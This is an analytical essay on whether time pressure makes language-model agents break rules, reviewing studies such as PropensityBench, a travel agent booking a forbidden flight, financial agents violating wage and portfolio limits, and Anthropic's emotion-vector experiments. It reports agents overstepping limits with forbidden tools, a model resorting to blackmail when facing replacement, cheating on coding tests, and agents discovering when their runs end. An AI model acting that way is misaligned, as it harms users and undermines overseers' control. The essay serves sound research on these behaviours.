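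Legal deadlines may also explain part of the American surge in December approvals. If a company applied in late December under the 12-month clock, the FDA's deadline fell in the following December. Surges before national holidays in several countries are harder to explain this way. If they reflect haste, people may hurry to meet a date even when missing it would bring almost no penalty. A trade-off account that counts only formal penalties has trouble explaining this, but people may also value finishing before a holiday.

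Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly over the year, or placing some drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. A second review could also help show whether haste or riskier drugs explain the safety problems with December approvals. Reviewers with no deadline could re-examine random samples of approvals from December and from quieter months, without knowing which were which. If they found more overlooked evidence in the December files, haste would be the more likely cause. They would find little new evidence if the first reviewers had seen it all and the drugs were riskier.

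## Language-model agents given deadlines

A researcher can restart a language-model agent from the same point many times and change a single message, so that some runs have a deadline and others don't. Harder cases therefore can't end up closer to the deadline, as they might in FDA drug review, where the same drug can't be reviewed both with and without one. However, the agent's deadline is often just a sentence in that message, with no actual time limit.

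In tests of this kind, agents have broken rules more often under pressure that includes a deadline, but the tests provide much less evidence that the deadline is the reason.

### A permitted tool that never works

The largest of these tests, *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, November 2025), gave 12 models a job to do, a permitted tool for doing it and a forbidden one. Its 979 scenarios used simulated tools and covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources. In one scenario, the forbidden tool gained access to logs by forcibly raising the agent's own privileges.

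The agent's instructions named the forbidden tool, described the harm it would do and stated that either tool would finish the job. The agent had to gather information with several other tools before it could call the permitted tool. Every call then returned an error message and an explanation that the fault was in the system behind the tool. The forbidden tool required no information and worked immediately.

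The agent had up to 12 turns before any pressure began. If it had not used the forbidden tool by then, it received a message pressing it to finish and got up to 12 more turns. There were 12 such messages, each stronger than the last, for a total of 13 stages. The run ended early only if the agent used the forbidden tool. If the agent gave up on the job, which was the safe response, it received the next message sooner.

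Each run used one of six kinds of pressure: time, money, scarce computing resources, threats to the agent's survival, offers of power, or weak oversight. In the time messages, the deadline ranged from more than six months to less than an hour away. The stated losses from a delay also grew from under 5% of operations to over 95%, the tone became more urgent, progress checks became more frequent, the agent had more resources available, and the sender changed from an automated notice to a senior executive or board member. Any of these changes could have affected the "time" score.

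The table shows how often each model used the forbidden tool. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows what would happen if each model's chance of breaking the rule at every stage stayed the same as before any pressure.

| Model | Before any pressure | By the end, time pressure | By the end, average of all kinds | By the end, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 12.6% | 10.5% | 25.1% |
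| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 16.9% | 15.8% | 65.2% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 28.7% | 33.2% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 44.4% | 46.1% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 80.2% | 77.8% | 38.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 15.9% | 12.2% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 53.1% | 55.4% | 80.7% |
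| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 67.3% | 66.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 20.1% | 22.9% | 48.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 68.6% | 75.2% | 100.0% |

On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end. The average for time pressure was 46.4%, and averages across all types of pressure ranged from 42.8% for offers of power to 49.0% for money. Because different types of messages had similar effects, their content may have mattered less than the fact that they kept coming.

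### Pressure or repetition

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that pressure greatly increases the use of forbidden tools. But the 18.6% covers one stage and the 46.9% covers all 13, so the agents had many more chances to break the rule. If the chance at each stage is p and the stages are independent, the share of runs in which the agent has broken the rule by the end is

1 − (1 − p)^13

GPT-4o broke the rule in 4.7% of scenarios before any pressure. With no effect from the messages, that rate would have stayed constant and led to violations in 46.5% of scenarios by the end, and the measured figure was 46.1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash started at 3.7%, which would have led to 38.7% at a constant rate, but it reached 77.8%. The other ten models all finished below the figures that constant rates would have given, most of them far below.

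Pressure may still have affected the other 11 models, because the stages are unlikely to be independent. An agent that has refused once in a scenario will probably refuse again, partly because its earlier refusal is still in the text it is working from. In the extreme case, GPT-4o without pressure would always use the forbidden tool in 4.7% of scenarios and never in the rest. Twelve neutral messages would then have left its score at 4.7%, and the whole rise to 46.1% would be due to pressure. The published totals are compatible with both this extreme and fully independent stages.

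The researchers also published the share of each model's failures that occurred at each stage. Combining these shares with the overall scores gives a rough rate of rule-breaking among the runs still in progress at each stage. GPT-4o's rate was about 4% before any pressure, 11% after the first message and 2% after the second, and then stayed between about 2% and 6%. The close match with the constant-rate figure is therefore a coincidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate jumped from about 4% to 28% after the first message and stayed above 25% for the next two, so repetition alone does not explain that model's failures well.

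Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule-breaking rate fell from about 37% before any pressure to 34% after the first message and 26% after the second. Pressure may still have had an effect, because the scenarios in which the model breaks the rule most readily drop out first, so the rate should fall over time unless something pushes it up.

A shortage of time does not easily explain the sharp rise after the first message, which was the mildest and, in its time-pressure version, put the deadline more than six months away. If agents were reacting to how little time they had left, most of the increase should have come near the end. Any message asking an agent to carry on after a failure might have had much the same effect. However, the rates by stage are averages over all six kinds of pressure, so time pressure alone might show a different pattern.

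The main results don't include a control group that received 12 neutral messages, such as plain requests to continue, which would show how much of the rise is due to repetition. To isolate the deadline's effect, the researchers could also send every agent the same messages from the same sender and change only the date.

A second problem is that the permitted tool would not have worked however much time an agent had, so agents with six months and agents with an hour both had to break the rule or leave the job unfinished. The railway shunters faced much the same choice, because their rule book made it impossible to couple some wagons. A close deadline could still matter, because an agent with six months can reasonably wait for someone to repair the tool. But the experiment cannot show whether agents abandon a safe method because it is too slow, as hurried nurses and roofers seem to do.

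### What the models knew

Few of the agents could have broken the rule out of ignorance. When the researchers asked the models directly whether they could use the forbidden tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of scenarios. The forbidden calls therefore look more like violations than errors. But a correct answer to a direct question does not show that the rule affected the model's output many messages later.

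When the researchers gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names but left the warnings about the consequences unchanged, average use of these tools rose from 46.9% to 64.2%. For o4-mini, it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Some models seem to have relied more on the alarming names than on the warnings in their instructions.

GPT-4o made more than 90% of its forbidden calls immediately after a pressure message. Sehwag and colleagues take this as a sign that pressure quickly overrides safety. However, GPT-4o also gave up on the job in about half of all stages, and each time it did, it received another pressure message next. With so few turns between messages, many of its calls were bound to come right after one.

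All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. Scores also varied widely between models of the same period. Under time pressure, o3 used the forbidden tool in 12.6% of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 81.8%, so an average over models is a poor guide to any one of them.

### Tokyo by nine o'clock

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, March 2026) describes a case in which an agent could not meet a deadline without breaking a rule. The agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without flying, but found that the fastest train route would arrive five hours late. When the request stressed urgency, the agent wrote that it had to put the user's arrival first and booked a flight "as an exception". In the other version, it replied that no permitted route would arrive in time.

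The deadline was 09:00 in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. It created the conflict between the goal and the rule, but the urgent wording changed the outcome. That conclusion is tentative, because Jiang and Tang present the pair as an illustration rather than a count over many runs, and a model can respond differently to the same request in different runs.

An experimenter could properly test the deadline's effect in the same scenario by changing only the deadline, from 09:00 to 13:00, 13:50 and 15:00. The train arrives at about 14:00, so the agent would have no reason to fly if the deadline were 15:00. If it booked a flight more often with the 09:00 deadline than with the 13:50 one, that would suggest that how late the train is matters, not only whether it is late.

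Jiang and Tang's main results come from 1,000 tasks adapted from three existing tests of agents and a set of 50 medical consultations. They ran low-pressure and high-pressure versions of the tasks and measured the share of applicable rules that the agent followed, averaged over its steps.

| Model | Low pressure | High pressure | High pressure, hidden from the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.545 | 0.561 |
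| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 | 0.468 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 | 0.328 | 0.354 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.431 | 0.397 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 | 0.322 | – |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure, but they also broke many rules under low pressure. Even GPT-4o broke more than a quarter of the applicable rules when pressure was low.

Jiang and Tang argue that capable agents deliberately sacrifice safety to complete their tasks. GPT-4o's results fit this, since it reached its goal in 69% of high-pressure tasks, compared with 61% under low pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results don't fit, because its success rate fell from 66% to 59% even though it had the largest fall in rule-following. An agent that was simply performing worse on a harder task would show the same pattern.

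The high-pressure tasks also combined several kinds of pressure. Jiang and Tang's list includes limits on time, steps and money, as well as tools that keep failing, emotional users and tempting offers of unauthorised help. In one medical example, the agent was cut off from outside help while the patient was getting worse. GPT-4o's fall from 0.711 to 0.545 is therefore a response to the combined pressures, and the results don't show how much of the fall a deadline alone would cause.

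An earlier trial by the same researchers suggests that some of the fall in rule-following could occur without time pressure. They extended travel-planning tasks to more than 50 steps and, in another version, added random faults to the tools. Agents followed fewer rules in both cases, though nobody had told them the task was urgent. A long task with unreliable tools may be enough to make an agent lose track of its instructions.

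### Hiding the urgency

Jiang and Tang also tried to keep the pressure out of the agent's planning step. One call to the model turns the user's messages and the error logs into a neutral summary, and a second call makes the plan from that summary alone. If urgent wording causes the rule-breaking, this should prevent much of it.

The gains were modest. GPT-4o's rule-following under high pressure rose from 0.545 to 0.561, about a tenth of what it had lost under pressure. Qwen3-32B recovered about a fifth of its loss and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 40%. The published table has no margins of error, so the smallest of these gains might be due to chance.

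Jiang and Tang regard this as confirmation that agents break rules because they perceive pressure, not because the tasks are complex. For GPT-4o, the result points more the other way, because most of the fall remained after the summary removed the urgent language. Perhaps the summary let some of the urgency through. It also had to keep the deadline, since the planner needs to know when the traveller has to arrive to book a suitable train. In tasks where no plan could satisfy both the user and the rules, the conflict would remain even if the summary described it calmly.

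When the instructions stated the rules prominently and repeatedly, Qwen3-32B's score under high pressure rose from 0.328 to 0.409, but GPT-4o's fell from 0.545 to 0.511. Asking the models to check their plans for violations before acting made little difference to either.

Jiang and Tang had GPT-4o rate each agent's written reasoning from 0 to 5 to find out whether agents were making excuses for breaking rules. A firm refusal scored 0, breaking a rule through confusion or forgetting scored 2, and arguing that the goal justified breaking it scored 5. GPT-4o's own reasoning averaged 4.6 and Qwen3-8B's averaged 1.6. The researchers conclude that stronger models reason their way into breaking rules, while weaker ones forget them.

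The ratings seem reasonably sound, since they agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92% of a sample of 300 pieces of reasoning. The averages are harder to interpret, because an agent that refused in two-thirds of cases and argued its way past the rule in the rest would average about 1.7, almost the same as one that usually forgot. The reasoning an agent writes before breaking a rule also may not be what caused it to break the rule, just as a nurse's explanation may leave out her real reason for skipping a step.

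### Targets that become impossible to meet

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, used the kind of control that PropensityBench lacks, though they put agents under pressure from performance targets instead of deadlines. They also tested some newer models, including GPT-5.4 and GLM-5. Each agent made economic decisions over 30 periods and kept a memory of earlier ones. Nobody asked the agents to break a rule. The target became harder every ten periods for one group and stayed at its starting level for the other.

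In a wage-setting task, the agent's target for the last ten periods was to pay 2,200 yuan, which was below the legal minimum of 2,320. GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never set wages below the minimum, but Qwen3-Max did in all of its decisions in those periods and DeepSeek-V3.2 did in 70%. In a portfolio-management task, GPT-5.4 obeyed the limit on its holdings of a risky asset throughout the first ten periods, but broke it every time once no permitted trade could reach the target.

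With a fixed target, none of the eight models broke either rule in any period. Both groups ran for the same 30 periods, so repetition can't explain the difference. (The percentages leave out periods in which an agent took no action, so they may overstate how often an agent under pressure broke the rule instead of holding back.)

GPT-5.4 obeyed the wage law but ignored the portfolio limit, which suggests that resistance to pressure depends on the rule as well as the model. The violations began abruptly, when the target could no longer be met lawfully. A deadline might likewise have little effect until there is too little time for the safe method, and a large effect after that. Ling and colleagues' design could test this by keeping the target fixed and shortening the time allowed every ten periods.

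### Whether agents keep track of time

People usually have some sense of how long they have been working, but a language model has none unless the time appears in its input or it has a tool for checking. A deadline may therefore not affect it as the experimenter intends. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) tested this in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* by having pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four, five or six minutes. Each message used up time at 150 words a minute, roughly the speed of speech, and the agents knew this.

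GPT-5.1-chat-latest agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) when they were told only the total time at the start, and in 97 of 300 (32%) when each message also showed the time remaining. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but agents that saw the time remaining were much more likely to accept them.

When the researchers limited the number of messages to between five and nine instead of limiting the time, 98% to 100% of negotiations ended in a deal, so a lack of negotiating skill doesn't explain the failures. Five messages of the average length, 93 words, take about three minutes, so even the shortest time limit was long enough to reach an agreement. The agents seem to have found it much easier to act on a limit given in messages than one given in seconds.

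In follow-up experiments in May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues found that describing urgency in words could work better than a numerical countdown. Repeating the original time limit at every turn did not reliably help. This is consistent with the Tokyo example, where the agent's response changed with the wording even though the deadline was the same.

The negotiators had no rule to break, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about shortcuts, but it does show how a test of shortcuts could mislead. Suppose an experimenter mentions a one-hour deadline at the start and the agent follows every safety step. The agent may be resistant to time pressure, or it may have acted as if it had no deadline. Showing it the time remaining at each step would help to distinguish these explanations.

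### Limits on steps, text and context

Agents also work under limits other than time. A developer can cap the number of steps an agent takes or the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it reads and writes. The model's context window also limits how much text it can take in at once. An agent that expects to reach one of these limits before it finishes is under time pressure in much the same sense as a person with too little time.

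In September 2026, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, proposed a formula for this. In its simplest form, pressure depends on

(work remaining ÷ steps remaining) × urgency

where urgency is 1 for a neutral request and higher for a pressing one. The agent breaks a rule when the pressure outweighs a fixed penalty for doing so, which makes this a version of the trade-off account. Jiang and colleagues deduce that pressure must grow without limit as an agent nears its last step, even if nothing has gone wrong, so some drift away from the rules is inevitable.

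The formula predicts growing pressure only for an agent that has too few steps for the work, because the work remaining shrinks along with the steps left. Suppose a task needs ten steps and the agent has 20. With a neutral request, the pressure starts at 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 and falls to 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33, after five steps. If the task needs 12 steps and the agent has only ten, the pressure starts at 1.2, reaches 1.4 after five steps and is 3 before the last one. The prediction is sensible, but Jiang and colleagues derive it from theory and don't establish it by experiment. The paper's results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat the figures from March, so they are not independent support.

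A tight time limit can also cause ordinary errors. *Late but Valuable* (2026), a paper on how long a model should reason before a deadline, cites other 2026 research in which models under time pressure stopped reasoning too soon and gave wrong answers. It also cites Gaia2, a test with a simulated clock, in which performance on urgent tasks was worse at higher reasoning effort than at lower effort. More reasoning therefore doesn't always help, because a good answer may come too late to be useful.

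Stopping early is especially concerning when safety checks come last. A coding agent that stops before running the tests hands over code that may not work. Skipping tests that its instructions required in order to stay within a limit would be a violation, while skipping them because it wrongly concluded that the work was complete would be an error. An agent that overestimated how full its context window was could skip the tests even with plenty of room to run them.

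An experiment could separate the effect of the agent's estimate from that of the real limit. The researcher would give every agent the same task and the same context window, but tell some that 80% of it was free and others that only 5% was. The rules would require a slow check at the end. If agents skipped the check more often when they believed they were short of context, the belief would be the cause, because nothing else would differ. Unlike the permitted tool in PropensityBench, the check would work every time, so an agent would have no reason to skip it except to save context.

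## Which human mechanisms carry over to AI agents

An AI agent that skips a slow check to save context looks much like a nurse who skips one to save 30 seconds, but the causes may be quite different. The nurse has a body, a supervisor and a shift that ends, while the agent has only the text in its context and what it learned in training. Some explanations of human rule-breaking depend on having a body, and those may not carry over to agents.

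### Weighing the rule against the deadline

The trade-off account assumes the least about an agent. It requires only that the agent's choices favour finishing on time and that rules are not fixed limits, so a large enough gain can justify breaking one.

Jiang and colleagues write this as a sum that the agent tries to keep small. Each possible action scores

pressure × (estimated chance that the action fails) + penalty (if the action breaks a rule)

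Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agent breaks the rule once the pressure exceeds the penalty. This is correct only if the permitted action is certain to fail and the forbidden one is certain to work. If the permitted action instead has a 40% chance of failing, the pressure has to be more than 2.5 times the penalty. Such an agent should therefore keep to the rules under considerable pressure as long as the permitted action has a fair chance of working. Jiang and colleagues offer the formula as a description of behaviour, not of the calculations inside a language model.

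The best evidence comes from Ling, Han and Wang's tests of financial agents. Some agents obeyed a limit until no permitted action could reach the target, then broke it. Others never broke the wage law, so they treated it either as absolute or as something to break only for a very large benefit. Agents often give reasons that sound like a trade-off. When Sehwag and colleagues sorted the justifications that agents wrote for using a forbidden tool, the most common was that the task required it. Some agents, most often the Gemini 2.5 models, argued that the benefits outweighed the risks. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro did the sorting, and the reason an agent writes may not be the real cause of its action.

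GPT-4o's higher success rate under pressure doesn't necessarily mean that it gained by breaking rules, because Jiang and colleagues count a justified refusal of an impossible task as a success.

The trade-off probably carries over to agents with deadlines, at least in some models. The main gap in the evidence is that the clearest findings involve performance targets rather than a shortage of time.

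### Rules that lose their influence

In people, attention narrowing depends on arousal and a limited capacity to take in information. A language model has no hormones, and it can draw on any part of its context window as it writes each word. A deadline doesn't shrink that window. The human mechanism is therefore unlikely to carry over directly, but two other processes could have a similar result.

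One mechanism that carries over is shorter reasoning. According to Sehgal and colleagues, earlier research found that models give shorter responses when a user expresses urgency, though the effect depends on the model and the difficulty of the task. An agent that writes less before acting has fewer chances to bring up a rule.

An agent may also lose track of a rule in a long context. When Jiang and Tang extended their travel-planning tasks beyond 50 steps, agents' compliance held up better for common-sense constraints than for explicit requirements such as a budget or a type of cuisine. This may be because training teaches a model what a sensible itinerary looks like, while a particular traveller's budget appears only in instructions many steps back. But those tasks had no deadline. In ordinary use, an agent's context is longest as its deadline approaches, so an observer could easily mistake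 an effect of the run's length for an effect of time pressure. A tight deadline might even help the agent follow its instructions by keeping the run short.

When asked, the models that Sehwag and colleagues tested almost always said that they could not use the forbidden tool. These answers don't show that the models considered the rule when they acted, so they don't rule out an explanation based on attention, though they seem to count against one.

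Asking an agent whether it may use a forbidden tool reminds it of the rule, because the answer depends on the line of the instructions that forbids the tool. The agent gets no such reminder when it acts. The latest text in its context is an error message or a demand to finish, and its next step may follow from that text with very little influence from the rule. Similarly, the seminarians who were late could say afterwards that the man in the doorway might have needed help, though some said this hadn't occurred to them as they passed.

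Other results from the same experiment are mixed. Agents broke the rules more often when the forbidden tools had harmless-sounding names, which suggests that the warnings alone had limited influence. But an agent that writes that the benefits outweigh the risks has mentioned the risks just before breaking the rule.

Researchers could measure the rule's influence by restarting a run just before the violation with the rule deleted from the instructions. If the agent then used the forbidden tool no more often than before, the rule had not been affecting its choice. If it used the tool much more often, the rule had been reducing violations without preventing them all. This method would avoid asking the agent a question that might change its behaviour.

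Deadlines may weaken the influence of rules on AI agents, but the strongest evidence so far concerns long tasks and misleading tool names, not time pressure.

### Training that rewards only finishing

Reinforcement learning could give an agent something like goal shielding. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, and the behaviour that scores higher becomes more likely. If the score depends only on whether the agent finishes, an attempt that skips a safety check scores as well as one that includes it, and scores better when the check would have left too little time to finish. Training could therefore make the agent more likely to skip checks in general.

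Jiang and Tang point out that standard tests of agents mostly count a run as successful if it reaches the goal, whatever the agent did on the way. Because these are test scores rather than training scores, they show only that training could plausibly have the same problem.

There is some evidence that agents can put finishing a task ahead of other instructions. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave agents 222 tasks and asked them to work on each for a set period. When the requested time for a task increased 16-fold, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 worked only 1.9 times as long. It usually overran the shortest requests and stopped early on the longest, because it mostly took as long as the task needed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked 12.1 times as long, so not all agents behave this way. Ignoring a request to keep working is also much less serious than breaking a safety rule.

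The agents that Sehwag and colleagues tested gave up on the job in about 20% of stages on average, which an agent whose only goal was to finish would be unlikely to do. A bias from training would also be permanent, unlike human goal shielding. A roofer may remember his safety line once the rush is over, but an agent with this bias would probably skip checks even when it had plenty of time. Goal shielding may therefore have a counterpart in AI agents, but one that may have little to do with deadlines.

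### Fatigue

Fatigue has no direct counterpart in AI agents, because a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, do not change while an agent works. The agent's performance may get worse during a long run because text builds up in its context, but an operator can quickly clear the context.

A model could still write like a tired person. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), by Sofroniew, Kauvar and other researchers at Anthropic, suggests that models trained on human text presumably represent ideas such as hunger and fatigue, but adds that they rarely express such states outside role-play. Anything resembling fatigue is unlikely to explain why agents take shortcuts.

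### Imitating people in a hurry

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. That text includes many descriptions of people who cut corners when they are short of time. An agent that receives an urgent message may take a shortcut because shortcuts often follow urgency in such text. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

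Unlike the trade-off account, this explanation implies that an imitating agent might take a shortcut that saves no time, and that the wording of the message should matter more than the number of minutes left. Consistent with this, the agent in the Tokyo example booked a forbidden flight only when the request stressed urgency, and the negotiating agents sometimes responded better to urgent words than to a countdown. But none of those experiments tested imitation. Imitation could also make an agent more careful, because human writing includes accounts of pilots who abandon a landing and nurses who refuse to be rushed.

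Models do not copy every human habit in judging time. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take (the planning fallacy), while the agents in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests mostly overestimated it. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) reports overestimates by a factor of five to ten on tasks in which agents used tools. These overestimates may themselves come from learning from human text. If a model learns how long a job takes from people who describe doing it by hand, it will give too high a figure for a program that works much faster, though this explanation is a guess.

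Imitation probably affects how agents respond to deadlines, because they are trained on so much human behaviour. No one knows how much of their rule-breaking it explains.

### Desperation inside the model

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and recorded its activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They call the resulting pattern an emotion vector. They could then measure how active a vector was during a task, or "steer" the model by strengthening or weakening the vector.

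In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learned that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The "desperate" vector spiked as the model wrote that only seven minutes remained and decided on blackmail. This version chose blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it. Anthropic reports that the released version rarely behaves this way.

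In another test, the model had to write a function that added up a list of numbers faster than was possible without cheating. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating and fell once its cheat had passed the tests. Across similar coding tasks, strengthening this vector increased cheating, while strengthening the "calm" vector reduced it. However, the time limit applied to the function and the model had no deadline, so the case is closer to an impossible target than to time pressure.

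The closest example to a shortage of time is a long coding session in which the "desperate" vector activated when the model generated text about how quickly it was using up its token budget. Anthropic presents this as an illustration and doesn't link the activation to a shortcut.

The steering experiments are good evidence that this pattern can increase cheating in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evidence that deadlines activate it is anecdotal, because the examples don't vary the deadline alone. Sofroniew and colleagues could test this by changing only the number of minutes left. They already did this with the dose in a message about taking a painkiller, and found that activation of the "afraid" vector rose as the dose became dangerous.

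*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the emotion vectors may not represent emotions. People use emotional language to describe having few options left, so a "desperate" vector could be tracking the lack of options. Peiris notes that in Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, strengthening positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions and strengthening negative ones reduced them. Strengthening the "desperate" vector in Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes increased cheating without any sign of desperation in the text.

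This objection is more about what to call the pattern than whether it matters, since steering changed the rate of cheating in either case. But the name could affect the remedy. If the pattern tracks a lack of options, making the model calmer may change its tone without removing the cause of the cheating. Peiris suggests checking whether other internal features linked to cheating become active before the "desperate" vector does. If they do, the vector may be a by-product of a choice the model has already started to make.

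If Peiris is right, the pattern may also be part of how a model makes a trade-off. An agent that takes a shortcut only when it has no permitted options left needs some internal signal that none are left.

The findings give little support to attention narrowing in AI agents. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the vectors change Claude's output without the reorganisation of attention, decision speed and motivation that emotion produces in animals and people. Sofroniew and colleagues also found no persistent emotional state in the model's activity, although the model can refer back to earlier text. A deadline may make an agent break rules through a pattern like this one, but nobody has shown the whole chain from the deadline to the violation.

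### How a model can tell the time

A language model has no internal clock, so often its only sign of a deadline is a message that mentions one. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes how a model might work out how much time has passed. It could use a time written in the text, the amount of text it has received, or the amount it has written, if it had a figure for its own speed. Estimates based on the amount of text can be far off, since a user can paste in a long document in a second.

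Models often fail to make such adjustments. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they often ignored the time between messages when deciding whether to use a tool. For example, an agent may rely on outdated information instead of looking it up again. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko note that such failures continue even when the messages have timestamps. In the negotiation experiments, telling agents to track the time themselves helped some models and made others worse.

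Some of the newest agents can keep time well when they have a clock. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's tests, where every agent could check the time, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the researchers removed the time cues and asked how long a run had taken, the typical error grew fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable. Astra also did not always work for the whole time. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish and then told the computer to sleep.

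An agent that trades care for speed when time is short could take unnecessary shortcuts if it overestimates how long tasks take. Suppose it has an hour left and a careful review of its own code would take ten minutes. If it overestimates by a factor of five to ten, it expects the review to take 50 to 100 minutes and may skip it, even though it has plenty of time.

An agent could also react to a deadline that nobody mentioned. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation by Von Arx and colleagues into agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. These agents used a "heartbeat", a signal sent to an outside service, to find out when their runs would end. A researcher who wants a group without a deadline would therefore have to check that the agents hadn't discovered the experiment's time limit.

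### An experiment to separate the explanations

An experiment could distinguish between several of these explanations by varying whether the deadline has consequences, whether the agent gets a reminder of the rule, and whether there is time to follow it.

Suppose a coding agent has just fixed a bug. Its instructions require it to run the full test suite before submitting the fix, but a faster command submits it without testing. The agent then receives an urgent message that the fix is due in 20 minutes. It can run the tests, skip them, or tell a person that it can't finish properly in time. Every run starts from the same saved point, so context length can't explain differences between runs.

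- **Deadline:** in half the runs, the system rejects late fixes, and the agent sees a countdown and a notice saying so. In the others, the urgent message is the same, but the agent sees the time elapsed and a notice that late fixes count in full.
- **Reminder:** half the agents see the testing rule again just before they have to choose. The others see a line of similar length about formatting.
- **Time for the tests:** the tests take either ten minutes or 40, and the agent can see which. They always work.

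This gives eight groups. The accounts predict different patterns of skipped tests.

| Account | When the tests don't fit | When the deadline is real | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | Much more skipping, if the deadline is real | Much more skipping, if the tests don't fit | Little change |
| Attention narrowing | Little change | Perhaps somewhat more skipping | Much less skipping |
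| Goal shielding | Little change, with skipping even when they fit | Little change | Slightly less skipping |
| Imitation of hurried people | Little change | Little change | Uncertain |
| Desperation | More skipping | More skipping | Little change |

The trade-off account makes the most specific prediction, that agents will often skip tests only when the deadline is real and the tests take 40 minutes. If they also skipped the ten-minute tests, correctly weighing the time couldn't be the reason. They might be overestimating how long the job will take, so the researchers should ask for an estimate in a separate copy of each run, where the question can't influence the choice.

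The eight groups would not separate imitation from goal shielding very well, so it would help to add groups that get a calmly worded message. Skipping should drop a lot after the calm message if imitation causes it, and stay about the same if the cause is a bias from training that rewards only finishing.

The desperation and trade-off accounts predict similar behaviour, so telling them apart requires access to the model's internal activity. Researchers could strengthen the "calm" vector when the deadline is real and there isn't enough time to run the tests. If the agent then skipped the tests less often while its estimates of the time and the consequences stayed the same, a simple trade-off between the two would not explain the change.

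Running 20 different programming tasks five times each in every group would take 800 runs, or 100 per group. If the true rate of skipping were 20% in one group and 40% in another, comparing them would detect the difference nearly 90% of the time, assuming the runs are independent. The tasks need to vary because 100 runs of a single task would show only how agents behave in that task.

Like other experiments of this kind, this one would be weaker if the agent recognised it as a test. More than one explanation could also be true of the same model. For example, a reminder might halve the skipping while a deadline with real consequences still doubled it.

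### Whether to use human analogies at all

A critic could say that comparing agents with hurried people does more harm than good. The human mechanisms involve bodies, careers and fear of injury, and giving an agent's behaviour the same name can make it seem explained. Jiang and colleagues state that pressure is not a psychological state of the model, yet they label one part of their formula "Anxiety of Failure". That part is only a pressure level multiplied by an estimated probability, and the label adds nothing to the prediction.

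Fable 5.1's timekeeping is a case where an analogy with people can mislead. The model tends to overrun when asked to work for a short time and stop early when asked to work for a long time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found a simple cause: Fable mostly worked for as long as the task required. But the pattern resembles Vierordt's law, the finding that people overestimate short periods and underestimate long ones. Someone who inferred that the model perceives time as people do might have tried to correct its perception of time, when the problem was how it decided to stop.

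Anthropic replies that researchers who avoid human comparisons could miss a cause of bad behaviour, because a model that learned from human writing and plays a human-like character may well have developed patterns that resemble human psychology. The steering results support this reply, since researchers who looked for desperation found a pattern that changed how often the model cheated. The results don't show that the model feels anything, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. They also come from the company that built the model, and outside researchers would need access to its internal activity to repeat them.

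The critic is right that a resemblance is weak evidence of a shared cause, which is a reason to test analogies rather than avoid them. The trade-off account needs no analogy, so the comparison with desperate or inattentive people is worth keeping only if it predicts something that the trade-off account doesn't, such as a large effect from a reminder that contains no new information.
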